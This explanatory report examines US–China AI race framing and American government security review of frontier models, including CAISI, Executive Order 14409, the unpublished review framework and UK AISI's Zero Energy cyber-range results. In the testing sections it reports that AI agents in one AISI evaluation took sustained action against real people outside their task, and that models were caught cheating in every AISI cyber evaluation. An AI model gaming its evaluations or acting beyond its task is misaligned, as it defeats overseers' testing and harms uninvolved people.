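# Security Review of Frontier AI Models in the US–China Race

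## What the race is about and what a security review is

The United States and China develop most of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and American officials and company executives often describe the two countries as racing. This race framing presents AI development as a contest between states that one side will win, so that people judge a policy by its effect on who is ahead. In a security review, a government examines an AI model for dangers to national security, such as help with cyberattacks, usually before wide release. Governments aim these reviews at frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of ability reached so far.

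If AI is a race, a security review may slow a country down, because government testers need time to examine a finished model. How much the delay matters depends on what the countries are racing for, and American officials have named several different goals.

### What there is to win

The most familiar goal of the race is to have the best model. "America must have the most powerful AI systems in the world," the White House wrote in *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025. The natural measure of progress toward this goal is the lead, which is the time between one country's best model reaching a level of ability and the other country's best model matching it. Analysts in 2026 mostly counted the lead in months.

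Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, gave a different answer in September 2025. "The metric is market share," he told a conference audience, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China*. He meant share of the whole "stack" of chips, models and applications, and the US would win if most of the world ran on the American stack. Krishnan suggested measuring this by counting tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Axios thought tokens would be hard to count, especially for Chinese systems.

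What counts as good policy depends on how the race is measured. At the same event, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argued that selling American chips to China is self-defeating, since even older chips help Chinese companies improve their models. Krishnan replied that the sales slow Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker, by taking revenue away from it. Each has a point by his own measure, because a chip sold to a Chinese laboratory adds to America's share of the chip market and may also shorten the country's lead in models.

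Military advantage is a further aim. The administration argues in the Plan, reproduced in full in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), that the armed forces must "aggressively adopt" AI to keep their global preeminence. It also recommends regular comparisons of AI adoption by the national security establishments of the United States, its competitors and its adversaries. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, welcomed that idea in CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), an annotated edition of the document. He wrote that the United States had no standing capacity to make such comparisons because the intelligence agencies focus on foreign countries, the Commerce Department focuses on domestic industry, and the two rarely combine their findings.

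Another measure is how widely AI is used across the economy. The administration wrote in the Plan that the bottleneck is slow adoption, not necessarily the supply of models. It said adoption was particularly slow in large, established organisations and in fields such as healthcare, where people distrust the technology or face complicated rules. A country could build the best model and still do badly by this measure if its hospitals never used it.

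"Dominance", the stated American goal, can refer to any of these, and a country can lead on one while trailing on another. In the summer of 2025, for example, America led in the most capable models but trailed in open-weight ones. (A model's weights are the numbers that make it up once trained. Anyone who has them can run the model, and an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download.) In the Plan, the White House called America the global leader in models, computing hardware and data centre construction, which was fair as far as the very best models were concerned. In the same month as the Plan, Caleb Withers, also of CNAS, noted that Chinese open-weight models were beating American ones in both capability and usage.

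The split continued after that summer. In July 2026 CAISI, the US government's model-testing body, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly examined the Chinese model Kimi K3. They found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber ability, according to AISI's summary. Delaying a closed American model by a month would directly shorten the American lead in capability. It would affect the contest over downloadable models much less, where in 2025 America lacked strong models to offer.

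### From "safe and trustworthy" to "dominance"

The US government's language on AI changed quickly. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, focused on the safe and trustworthy development of AI. Donald Trump rescinded it on returning to office in January 2025 and signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The new order made it US policy to keep America dominant in AI and directed officials to write an action plan. In February, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety.

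The Plan followed in July. Biometric Update's *White House AI Action Plan charts high stakes path to global dominance* lists its authors as Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, Marco Rubio, then national security adviser, and David Sacks, the White House "AI czar". They open by stating that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", which they compare to the space race. They say that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and collect the economic and military benefits. Chilukuri argued that talking publicly of dominance may make it harder for the government to persuade allies, who already worry about depending on American cloud companies, to build on American technology.

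Concern about dangerous models continued after Biden left office. The law firm Steptoe observed that the phrase "AI safety" appears nowhere in the Plan, but found much of the subject there under other names. Kratsios, Rubio and Sacks ask for research into why models behave as they do, better ways to control them, and an "evaluations ecosystem" to measure them. A section heading near the end calls for the government to be "at the Forefront of Evaluating National Security Risks in Frontier Models".

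That section uses the race as an argument for testing. The most powerful systems may soon assist with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Because America is ahead, the dangers that testers find in American models today are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have. On this view, the lead makes testing worth doing because it provides warning time, and a longer lead provides more of it.

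Under that argument, a warning is useful only if people act on it before a rival's model catches up, for instance by repairing vulnerable software. The passage does not mention holding back an American model while they do so. In 2025, the White House wanted both to win the race and to inspect the leading models, but it had not yet said what would happen if an inspection took longer than developers wanted.

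The Plan made CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, responsible for most of this work. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. It was founded under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it a few months after Vance's Paris speech. Under its old name, it worked with the British institute to test models before release, including an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. The joint work on Kimi K3 suggests that much of this practice continued after the renaming.

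Under the Plan, CAISI is to work with American developers to examine their frontier models for national security risks. It is also to examine Chinese models for hidden backdoors, malign foreign influence and agreement with Communist Party talking points. In addition, it is to assess how the two countries' systems compare and how widely people adopt foreign ones. The same office therefore reviews the security of American models and helps judge how the US is doing in the race. Steptoe pointed out that CAISI cannot issue regulations and that the evaluations in the Plan appeared to be voluntary, so its testers depend on developers' willingness to give them access.

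### How a security review works

Reviews differ between countries and from one model to the next, but most have the same five parts.

1. Access. The developer lets government testers use the model. They may reach it over the internet much as a customer does, or get a version with its refusals switched off, or in principle the weights themselves. It also matters which agency gets in. In April 2026 Anthropic was holding back Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. The National Security Agency (NSA) and CAISI had access to it, while CISA, the agency that helps protect civilian networks, did not, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*.

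2. Tests. For cyber ability these run from short hacking puzzles up to cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model has to carry out an attack from beginning to end. Scores depend partly on the testers' budget. AISI has found that letting a model use more computing power changes both its measured ability and how fast the whole field appears to be moving. It has also caught models cheating in every one of its cyber evaluations.

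3. Threshold. Somebody has to decide how much ability is too much, preferably before seeing the scores. OpenAI publishes the thresholds it applies to its own models. The American government's cyber benchmark is classified, and under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 the director of the NSA decides which models pass the line.

4. Result. The testers set the scores against the threshold and tell the developer, other agencies or the public. A result holds for one version of a model, which the testers ran with certain tools and a certain budget.

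5. Consequence. Possibly none. The developer may strengthen its safeguards, give defenders early use of the model so that they can find and fix weaknesses, or delay release. In a stricter system the government could forbid release altogether.

Most of the political dispute is about the last step. Testing need not reduce the country's lead if it runs while the developer prepares for launch, but delaying the launch after the test result does reduce it.

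Testing also carries risks. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, outside their task. The institute had given them internet access because a real attacker would have it. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it then stopped its highest-risk cyber evaluations and could not resume most of its testing until October. By then it had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring runs as they happened and reconsidered how it designs the tests. A government that depends on one testing body can lose weeks to such a pause through no fault of the developer.

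People often confuse security review with four other practices. The most similar is a developer's own safety testing. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tests its models, compares the results with its own thresholds and decides what to do. It may do this carefully, and it has reported unwelcome findings. Before releasing Astra, it announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the threshold for the most serious cyber abilities. But the company is judging its own product, and it knows only about the threats a company can detect, while an intelligence agency may know which systems a hostile state is trying to enter.

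Licensing goes further than review. Where a licence is compulsory, a developer may not release a model until the state agrees, so an unfinished examination is enough to block the release. Executive Order 14409 expressly does not authorise such a scheme, as Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) explains. Critics of review sometimes argue as though it were already licensing. They have some reason to worry that review could become licensing, since the Plan recommends that regulators explore using evaluations when they apply existing law, and Steptoe thought that evaluations could prompt binding rules later.

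An export control is a legal limit on giving technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. It depends mainly on who receives the technology, whereas a security review examines what a model could do in anyone's hands, including an American criminal's. The Plan discusses export controls at length, including location checks on advanced chips and new controls on the components of chipmaking machines. Steptoe expected such measures to carry civil and criminal penalties, unlike the voluntary evaluations.

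Procurement rules cover only what the government buys. The Plan would have federal agencies contract only with developers whose language models are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". Developers could still sell a model that failed this condition to other customers, and meeting it would not rule out strong hacking ability.

### A public example: the Zero Energy test

Because the American benchmark is secret, the best public information on what a cyber test involves comes from Britain. On 1 December 2026 AISI, part of the British government's science and technology department, published results for three OpenAI models on a new cyber range called Zero Energy. According to the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the test was whether a model could find and exploit its own route through a company network that had been through a security design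 review and had "no intentionally planted route to compromise".

This was a large step up from the institute's earlier ranges, in which experts had arranged weaknesses in a chain for the model to discover. The hardest result on record in April 2026 was for The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average.

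For Zero Energy, AISI and the American security company SpecterOps built the network of a fictional firm that does sensitive commercial research, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the network's security design. The firm had separate Windows systems for its corporate, management and research sides, with encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated machine for privileged administrators and automatic protection software on its computers. The model began on a machine loaded with standard hacking tools. It could reach the network but had no password for it. Without being told how, it had to obtain the research side's administrator password in hashed form, a scrambled version that an attacker can often use in place of the password itself.

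GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
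| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

AISI was as interested in how the models worked as in the score. The models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on knowledge of cryptography and operating system internals. AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour on its earlier ranges.

AISI's tests have many limits, and some matter more than others. AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, and it stressed in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the results therefore do not describe what an ordinary user of the public product could do. This is hardly a defect for a security review, because the reviewer wants to know what the model can do if someone gets round the safeguards or steals the weights.

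The absence of defenders is more serious. The network had automatic protection, but no security team watched it and no person or AI responded to alarms. In a well-run company, an intruder who needs 15 hours may be stopped sooner. Part of Windows' own protection was also off because it worked badly in the simulation. The network was small, had no real users and ran entirely on the firm's own premises, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services for logins and much else.

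A misconfigured router in the test setup also let the models disguise their traffic as internal and reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The test therefore gives good evidence about the models' ability to move through a hardened network, but much weaker evidence about their ability to get into one from outside.

None of this explains much of the difference between the models, because GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the same range, also with its safeguards off, and made no progress. Some of the omissions may also mean that the test understates what the models can do. AISI noted that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could each improve on these results, and it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

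OpenAI had already launched both Astra models when AISI published its report, so the report could inform defenders but not affect the decision to release. It led instead to advice from the NCSC, which warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the NCSC wanted organisations to reassess their resilience at once.

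One threshold for judging the result is OpenAI's published definition of "Critical", which a model can meet if it is able to "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy comes close to testing this ability directly, although on a single small network and with a head start. Nobody outside the classified process can work out how the two Astra models would compare with the American government's threshold.

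## How fear of losing to China shaped the American review

The American government applies its secret threshold under an executive order that President Trump at first refused to sign. He told reporters in May 2026 that the draft might get in the way of the country's lead over China, and twelve days later he signed a version with a shorter review period. The dates and drafts offer partial evidence that the rivalry with China shaped one feature of the review. Company lobbying, the limits of presidential power and quarrels between agencies better explain most of the others.

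### April and May: from Mythos to a cancelled ceremony

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but did not release it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to a small group of American technology companies and financial institutions whose software supports much of the internet. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) summarises press reports that the White House stopped Anthropic from admitting more companies, on national security grounds. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Mythos in tests by OpenAI and AISI, but officials paid less attention when OpenAI widened its own partner programme. By then the government was deciding who could use one American model without a written procedure.

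On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that CAISI would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from a policy of fast innovation without guardrails "in a bid to beat China". Days later CAISI's staff received unexplained instructions to take down the page about the agreements, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026).

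Officials were also contradicting one another in public. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying a process for future models "just like an FDA drug", which needs approval before sale. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, replied that the president was not in the business of "picking winners and losers", and Hassett retreated. Trump was due in Beijing for a summit that week, which caused further delay. One industry source told Axios that the administration might wait for the outcome before deciding anything about AI.

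By 19 May the White House had a draft executive order to describe to companies. The draft asked developers to voluntarily submit certain models for review by several agencies as early as 90 days before public release, according to E&E News' *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday*. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* that the draft put off deciding what to do if the reviewers found a model too dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated their support.

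On 21 May, Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI hours before the ceremony. He said "We're leading China, we're leading everybody" and that he did not want to hinder that lead (Associated Press, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*, 2026).

Other explanations for the postponement circulated the same day. *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source who said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". The source added that David Sacks, who had stepped down as AI czar in March but still advised the president, also hated the order. Sacks, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had all spoken to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (Nextgov, 2026) cites some of its sources as saying that several chief executives could not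 attend the ceremony.

Trump's statement is the only one of these accounts from a named source, but he objected to "certain aspects" of the draft without identifying them. The source who blamed his dislike of regulation was not neutral, having dismissed the order as something "doomers" wanted. The scheduling account is hard to reconcile with Kahn's report that executives were already travelling to Washington, though some may have been travelling while others could not come. These accounts can also be true together. A president who already dislikes regulation may be easily persuaded that it helps China.

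Supporters of the order regrouped under Wiles. Her allies included Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to WIRED's *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation*. Part of Trump's base also wanted more regulation. More than 60 of his supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had signed an open letter asking him to test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that favours such rules, 79% of Republican voters wanted government testing. Senior aides finally persuaded Trump by arguing that the administration could not put off a framework indefinitely, according to the University of Georgia's repost of *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. He approved the revised text on Monday 1 June and signed it the next day.

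### What section 3 of the order provides

Much of Executive Order 14409 is about cybersecurity rather than examining models. It tells agencies to strengthen government networks and sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. The review is in section 3. The order's text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework.

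The benchmark measures only a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through CISA) must develop it. These agencies must also determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", but the order then assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA. On a strict reading, the director sets the threshold. Defense One (2026) took the phrase to mean that the director decides which models cross it, and in practice the director probably does both. The director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The Commerce Department, where CAISI sits, is not on that list, although it has a consulting role in designing the whole system.

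Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access before release, subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. The order does not define "access", so it leaves open how much of the model the testers get.

The government can have access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". News reports often described this as 30 days before public release; Breaking Defense (2026), for example, wrote of 30 days "prior to publication". Public release can come months later. A developer might give the NSA a model on 1 September, release it to selected banks and utilities on 1 October and sell it to everyone in December. The order limits the government's head start over other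 early users, but not how long those users may have the model before the public does.

Developers are to "collaborate with the Federal Government" to choose the trusted partners, but the order gives neither side the final decision. The stated purposes are to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order also calls for helping rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate, but it does not specify that any of them will be a trusted partner.

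Section 3 ends with a clause under which nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause governs only how officials may read section 3. Officials keep their powers under other laws, including the power to control exports, which the administration used ten days later.

Like the May draft, the signed order has no procedure for a model that alarms its examiners. Under its closing provisions, the order creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue under it if the government took longer than 30 days.

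### June and July: restrictions before there was a framework

On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 was the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026), and the government had banned foreigners from using it. The ban removed it from public access altogether, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, presumably because a company cannot easily check every user's nationality.

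OpenAI came next. It had shown officials its plans for GPT-5.6 and the model's capabilities, and on 26 June it announced that, at the government's request, it would start with "a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners", whose identities it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the limited release "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch. On 8 July, twelve days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

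Neither restriction followed the procedure in section 3, because the agencies had not yet written it. In early July the government was still negotiating voluntary release standards with companies, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). Critics came to call the two restrictions licensing under another name.

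The events of these weeks fit poorly with the idea that fear of falling behind China drove American policy. In May, Trump had refused to sign a voluntary review because it might make the country lose its lead. Three weeks later, his administration forced one of the best American models off the market. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) attributed the withdrawal of Fable to "security fears", and in June those fears evidently outweighed concern about a delay. Rivalry with China may still have contributed to the withdrawal. Governments use export controls when they worry about what foreigners might obtain, so the administration may have restricted Fable 5 partly to keep it from Chinese users.

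### August onward: a framework known from leaks

On Monday 3 August a White House official said that the framework was complete by its deadline but would not say what was in it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. They had apparently not seen the finished version, since Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cited people familiar with the plans who said that those three companies and Meta had yet to see details. White House staff went through the framework with companies on 4 August. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement and that the administration decided not to publish the framework.

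Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on that meeting, who described it for Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). By their account, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and "national security risks", without clearly defining either term. Government employees would have limited access during the 30 days. Agencies would hold the models in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. Many companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework.

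The reported definition differs from the order in two ways. The order's benchmark covers only cyber ability, while "national security risks" could include much else, such as help with biological weapons. The order also does not distinguish between open and closed models. The drafters excluded open models at some point between June and August, and added that nothing in the framework should be interpreted as restricting them once released. Nobody outside the process could say whether foreign governments might qualify as trusted partners. Axios got no answer from Britain or the European Union for *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

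The administration did not publish the framework. Five Democratic senators sent the administration questions in early August (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026), and in September a coalition from left and right asked for the text, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress listed what remained unknown in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. There appears to have been no report of its release by early December, and the administration may have revised it in the meantime without outsiders knowing.

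### How rivalry with China could affect a review

Fear of China can lead officials to want different kinds of review. Officials who worry about losing the lead will want a short, light review. Those who expect Chinese models to threaten American networks soon will want early access to the best American models so that defenders can prepare. Those who worry that American technology will reach China will want tight control over who uses it.

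All of these people were in the White House in May. According to Kahn, Sacks sees the race as potentially existential and thinks regulation would make America fall behind. But he also argued for defensive work, telling Fox Business that "the real issue is not what the American labs do", because Chinese and other models would have advanced cyber abilities within about six months and America had to harden its systems first. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, were among the "AI hawks". A senior official quoted by TechCentral.ie said they wanted to do everything possible to stop the technology from "ending up in China".

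Comparing the May draft, which Trump rejected, with the signed order is a better test of how worry about China affected the order than showing that officials were thinking about China. Anything already in the draft cannot have resulted from his objection on 21 May, though an earlier worry about China could have shaped it. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, found two notable differences. The signed order cut the review window from 90 days to 30 and added the secretary of commerce to the list of officials whom the agencies must consult.

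### The shorter window

The evidence that fear of losing to China shaped the review is strongest for the 90-day window. Trump cited the US lead over China as his reason for rejecting the draft, and the window was the main thing that changed before he signed. The evidence is still weaker than the order of events suggests, because he did not mention the window in the remarks that reporters quoted, and companies had their own objections to 90 days.

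Several AI executives told WIRED that their companies might not be ready to share models 90 days before release. The problem is more practical than strategic, since developers may still be changing a model at that point. Some in industry wanted the window cut to 14 days, according to BGR, which makes 30 days look like a compromise. An industry source also asked whether giving a model to the American government for 90 days would stop a company from sharing it with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests.

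Sacks secured the shorter window, a source told Axios for *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). His reported arguments to Trump were about domestic regulation. According to Kahn, Politico reported that Sacks feared voluntary vetting would become licensing in practice and slow down releases, and that a future president could easily make it compulsory. These arguments rested on his belief that the US would lose to China if it slowed down. Musk and Zuckerberg run companies that build advanced models, so they had a commercial interest in a short review regardless of what China was doing.

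Lobbying and fear of China are hard to separate here because the lobbyists could appeal to that fear. Most likely, the companies and Sacks objected to a long review window, and fear of losing to China gave Trump a reason to take the objection seriously. No published account shows that he would have accepted 90 days if China had been far behind.

### Voluntary participation

The May draft already made the review voluntary, so Trump's objection cannot be the reason it is. According to Axios, some people involved pushed for a mandatory version, and Sacks helped defeat them. He and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, also pushed for the language against licensing. That language was probably in the May draft too, since BGR does not list it among the notable changes.

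The law provides a simpler explanation than fear of China for why the review is voluntary. An article in Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory system without an existing statute to rely on, and that the order invokes none. Without a new law from Congress, the courts would quickly have blocked a permit scheme, whether or not China had an AI industry.

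The export controls of 12 June complicate the argument a little, because they show that the executive branch could compel a particular company over particular models. But a power over exports is a poor basis for requiring companies to submit every advanced model for examination, including models offered only to Americans.

Habit and compromise were also reasons for a voluntary scheme. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order broadly continues an American preference for voluntary testing and partnerships with industry. Bessent and Wiles, whom TechCentral.ie placed in a middle camp between the White House factions, had called for companies to give the government a first look voluntarily. An article in Lawfare described section 3 as "conspicuously hands-off" and compared it to a "kick the tires" period that one of its authors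 had proposed earlier with Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser.

The race appears in the official justification, although the order never mentions China by name. The order's opening attributes American leadership partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", and it promises to enhance the country's "global AI dominance". The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) likewise presents the order as a way to keep America the global leader in AI innovation. This language shows how the administration wanted people to see a voluntary review. It is weak evidence that, without the race, the administration would have chosen a compulsory one, which it probably lacked the power to create.

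### Cyber abilities and the NSA

The focus on hacking was a response to Mythos. The White House had shown little interest in acting as a gatekeeper for new models until an American company announced Mythos, which the company considered too dangerous to release. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) called it the first model to trigger panic. Besides hacking, the 2025 Action Plan had asked for evaluations of chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, which the order's benchmark omits. The Congressional Research Service saw this as a continuing move from "AI safety", which includes questions such as whether a model shares human values, toward "AI security".

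China's progress was a second reason to hurry. Sacks said Chinese models were about six months from similar abilities, which would give defenders about that long to repair their systems. This argument applies most directly to the order's measures for strengthening networks. It also supports giving trusted partners early access to covered models, which they can use to find weaknesses in their own systems. It is less relevant to the threshold, since a criminal with access to Mythos would be dangerous whether or not China had a comparable model.

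The NSA's leading role looks more like the outcome of a contest within the government. According to Kahn's summary of *Washington Post* reporting, Commerce wanted to keep model testing at CAISI, while the intelligence agencies wanted it for themselves. The agencies had a reasonable case, because CAISI's experts do not necessarily have access to classified information and lack the knowledge of advanced hacking found in parts of the national security establishment. Since the order concerned hacking and the government wanted to classify the benchmark, the NSA was an obvious choice to make the decision.

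Personal influence also affected the division of work. Bessent had complained that a top White House cyber official was moving too slowly after Mythos, and *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) called the resulting dispute a turf clash. His department, the Treasury, ended up in charge of the vulnerability clearinghouse, although an industry source told Axios that its expertise in the area was unclear. Lawfare suggested that Bessent's "outsized" role in AI policy might explain the choice. Commerce then regained some influence when the later draft added it to the list of departments to be consulted. The NSA's work spying on China and defending against Chinese hackers may have helped its case, but these accounts describe a quarrel over authority and expertise, and nobody in them argues that the NSA should lead because America is in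 a race.

### Secrecy

The order classifies the benchmark, and there are good reasons to do so besides keeping it from Chinese intelligence. If the government published its tests, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and attackers could learn which techniques worry American agencies most.

The order does not classify the framework, but a White House official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" a document to everyone merely because it was unclassified. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported two defences of the decision not to publish it, national security and ongoing changes to the document. Either could involve China, but the reported defences do not mention it. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark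 but saw none to hide "how the program works".

Keeping the framework unpublished also helps an administration whose officials disagree, because they can change it without explaining why and avoid a public argument about which companies it favours. CAISI's page about its testing agreements disappeared in May, before there was any order or framework to protect, which suggests that the reluctance to publicise testing began earlier. The reason for that reluctance is not on record. Competition with China could explain why the benchmark is secret, but no evidence so far supports it as the reason for keeping the framework secret.

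### The exemption for open models

The framework leaves open-weight models alone, even though the administration is worried about China and many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. This is partly because a developer cannot recall an open model after releasing it, and a voluntary American process has no hold over a Chinese company. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said of two leading Chinese models, "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen."

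This does not explain why American open models are exempt before release. At that stage the government can examine an open model as easily as a closed one, and it has more reason to, because nobody can withdraw an open model if a danger is discovered after release. People have offered several other explanations for the exemption.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Axios that the administration seemed to fear "a closed AI oligopoly" more than it feared Chinese competitors. In his view, the government wanted to keep a few large companies from controlling the technology at home, even if the policy also helped Chinese developers.

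Industry influence is another possible explanation for the exemption. Staff from the chipmaker Nvidia took part in the August meetings. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, is a prominent advocate of open models. According to Axios, he had met Trump and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, the week before. Nvidia therefore had an opportunity to press for the exemption, but this does not establish what Huang asked for. The drafters may already have made their choice, since the White House said the framework was finished by 1 August.

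The race could also have been the reason for exempting open models. If America wants the world to build on its open models instead of Chinese ones, delaying their release would be self-defeating. The argument is coherent and would suit an administration that measures success by market share, but the published accounts don't attribute it to any official involved in the framework. The exemption was not necessarily settled, either. On 5 August, the day after the meeting with companies, The Daily Signal reported that the administration was already considering whether to extend the framework to open models.

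## The view that review costs America its lead

In May 2026 Trump refused to sign an order that might hinder America's lead over China, giving a short version of an argument that investors and officials had been making for years. On this view, America is only slightly ahead, and China catches up every week that a finished model spends with government examiners.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, made the case in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He rejected most warnings about the technology but called a Chinese victory "the single greatest risk of AI". He expected the Chinese Communist Party to use AI to control its own population and then spread that system abroad, so he wanted American companies to build as fast as they could. Vice President Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that "the AI future is not going to be won by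 hand-wringing about safety" but by building.

Neither man was discussing a month-long government review, but David Sacks applied the argument to one in May 2026, when he reportedly told Trump that vetting would slow down releases. A month later, after the government had restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the geopolitical forecasting firm Stratfor, argued that the restrictions threatened to slow American innovation and help Chinese companies develop competing models and sell them abroad. OpenAI went along with the limited preview of GPT-5.6 but did not believe that such a process "should become the long-term default".

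Together these statements amount to an argument with four premises:

1. America's lead is short.
2. Delaying the release of American models shortens it.
3. China will not delay its own models in return.
4. Losing the lead would be worse than the harms that review prevents.

The argument needs all four. If the lead were two years, for example, a month's delay would hardly matter.

### How long the lead is

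Nobody outside the companies can measure the lead exactly, because developers in both countries have unreleased models. Most analysts approximate it by measuring the gap between the best closed models, which are American, and the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open model's score on an index that puts models from different years on one scale, then found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published the Kimi weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because 29 more days had passed without a better open model.

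A lead measured this way grows by one day every day and drops suddenly when a rival releases a good model, so the figure of three months holds only for the date it was measured. It also depends on the starting point. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 24 October and offered it through its own apps before releasing the weights. Counting from that day, the gap was only 53 days.

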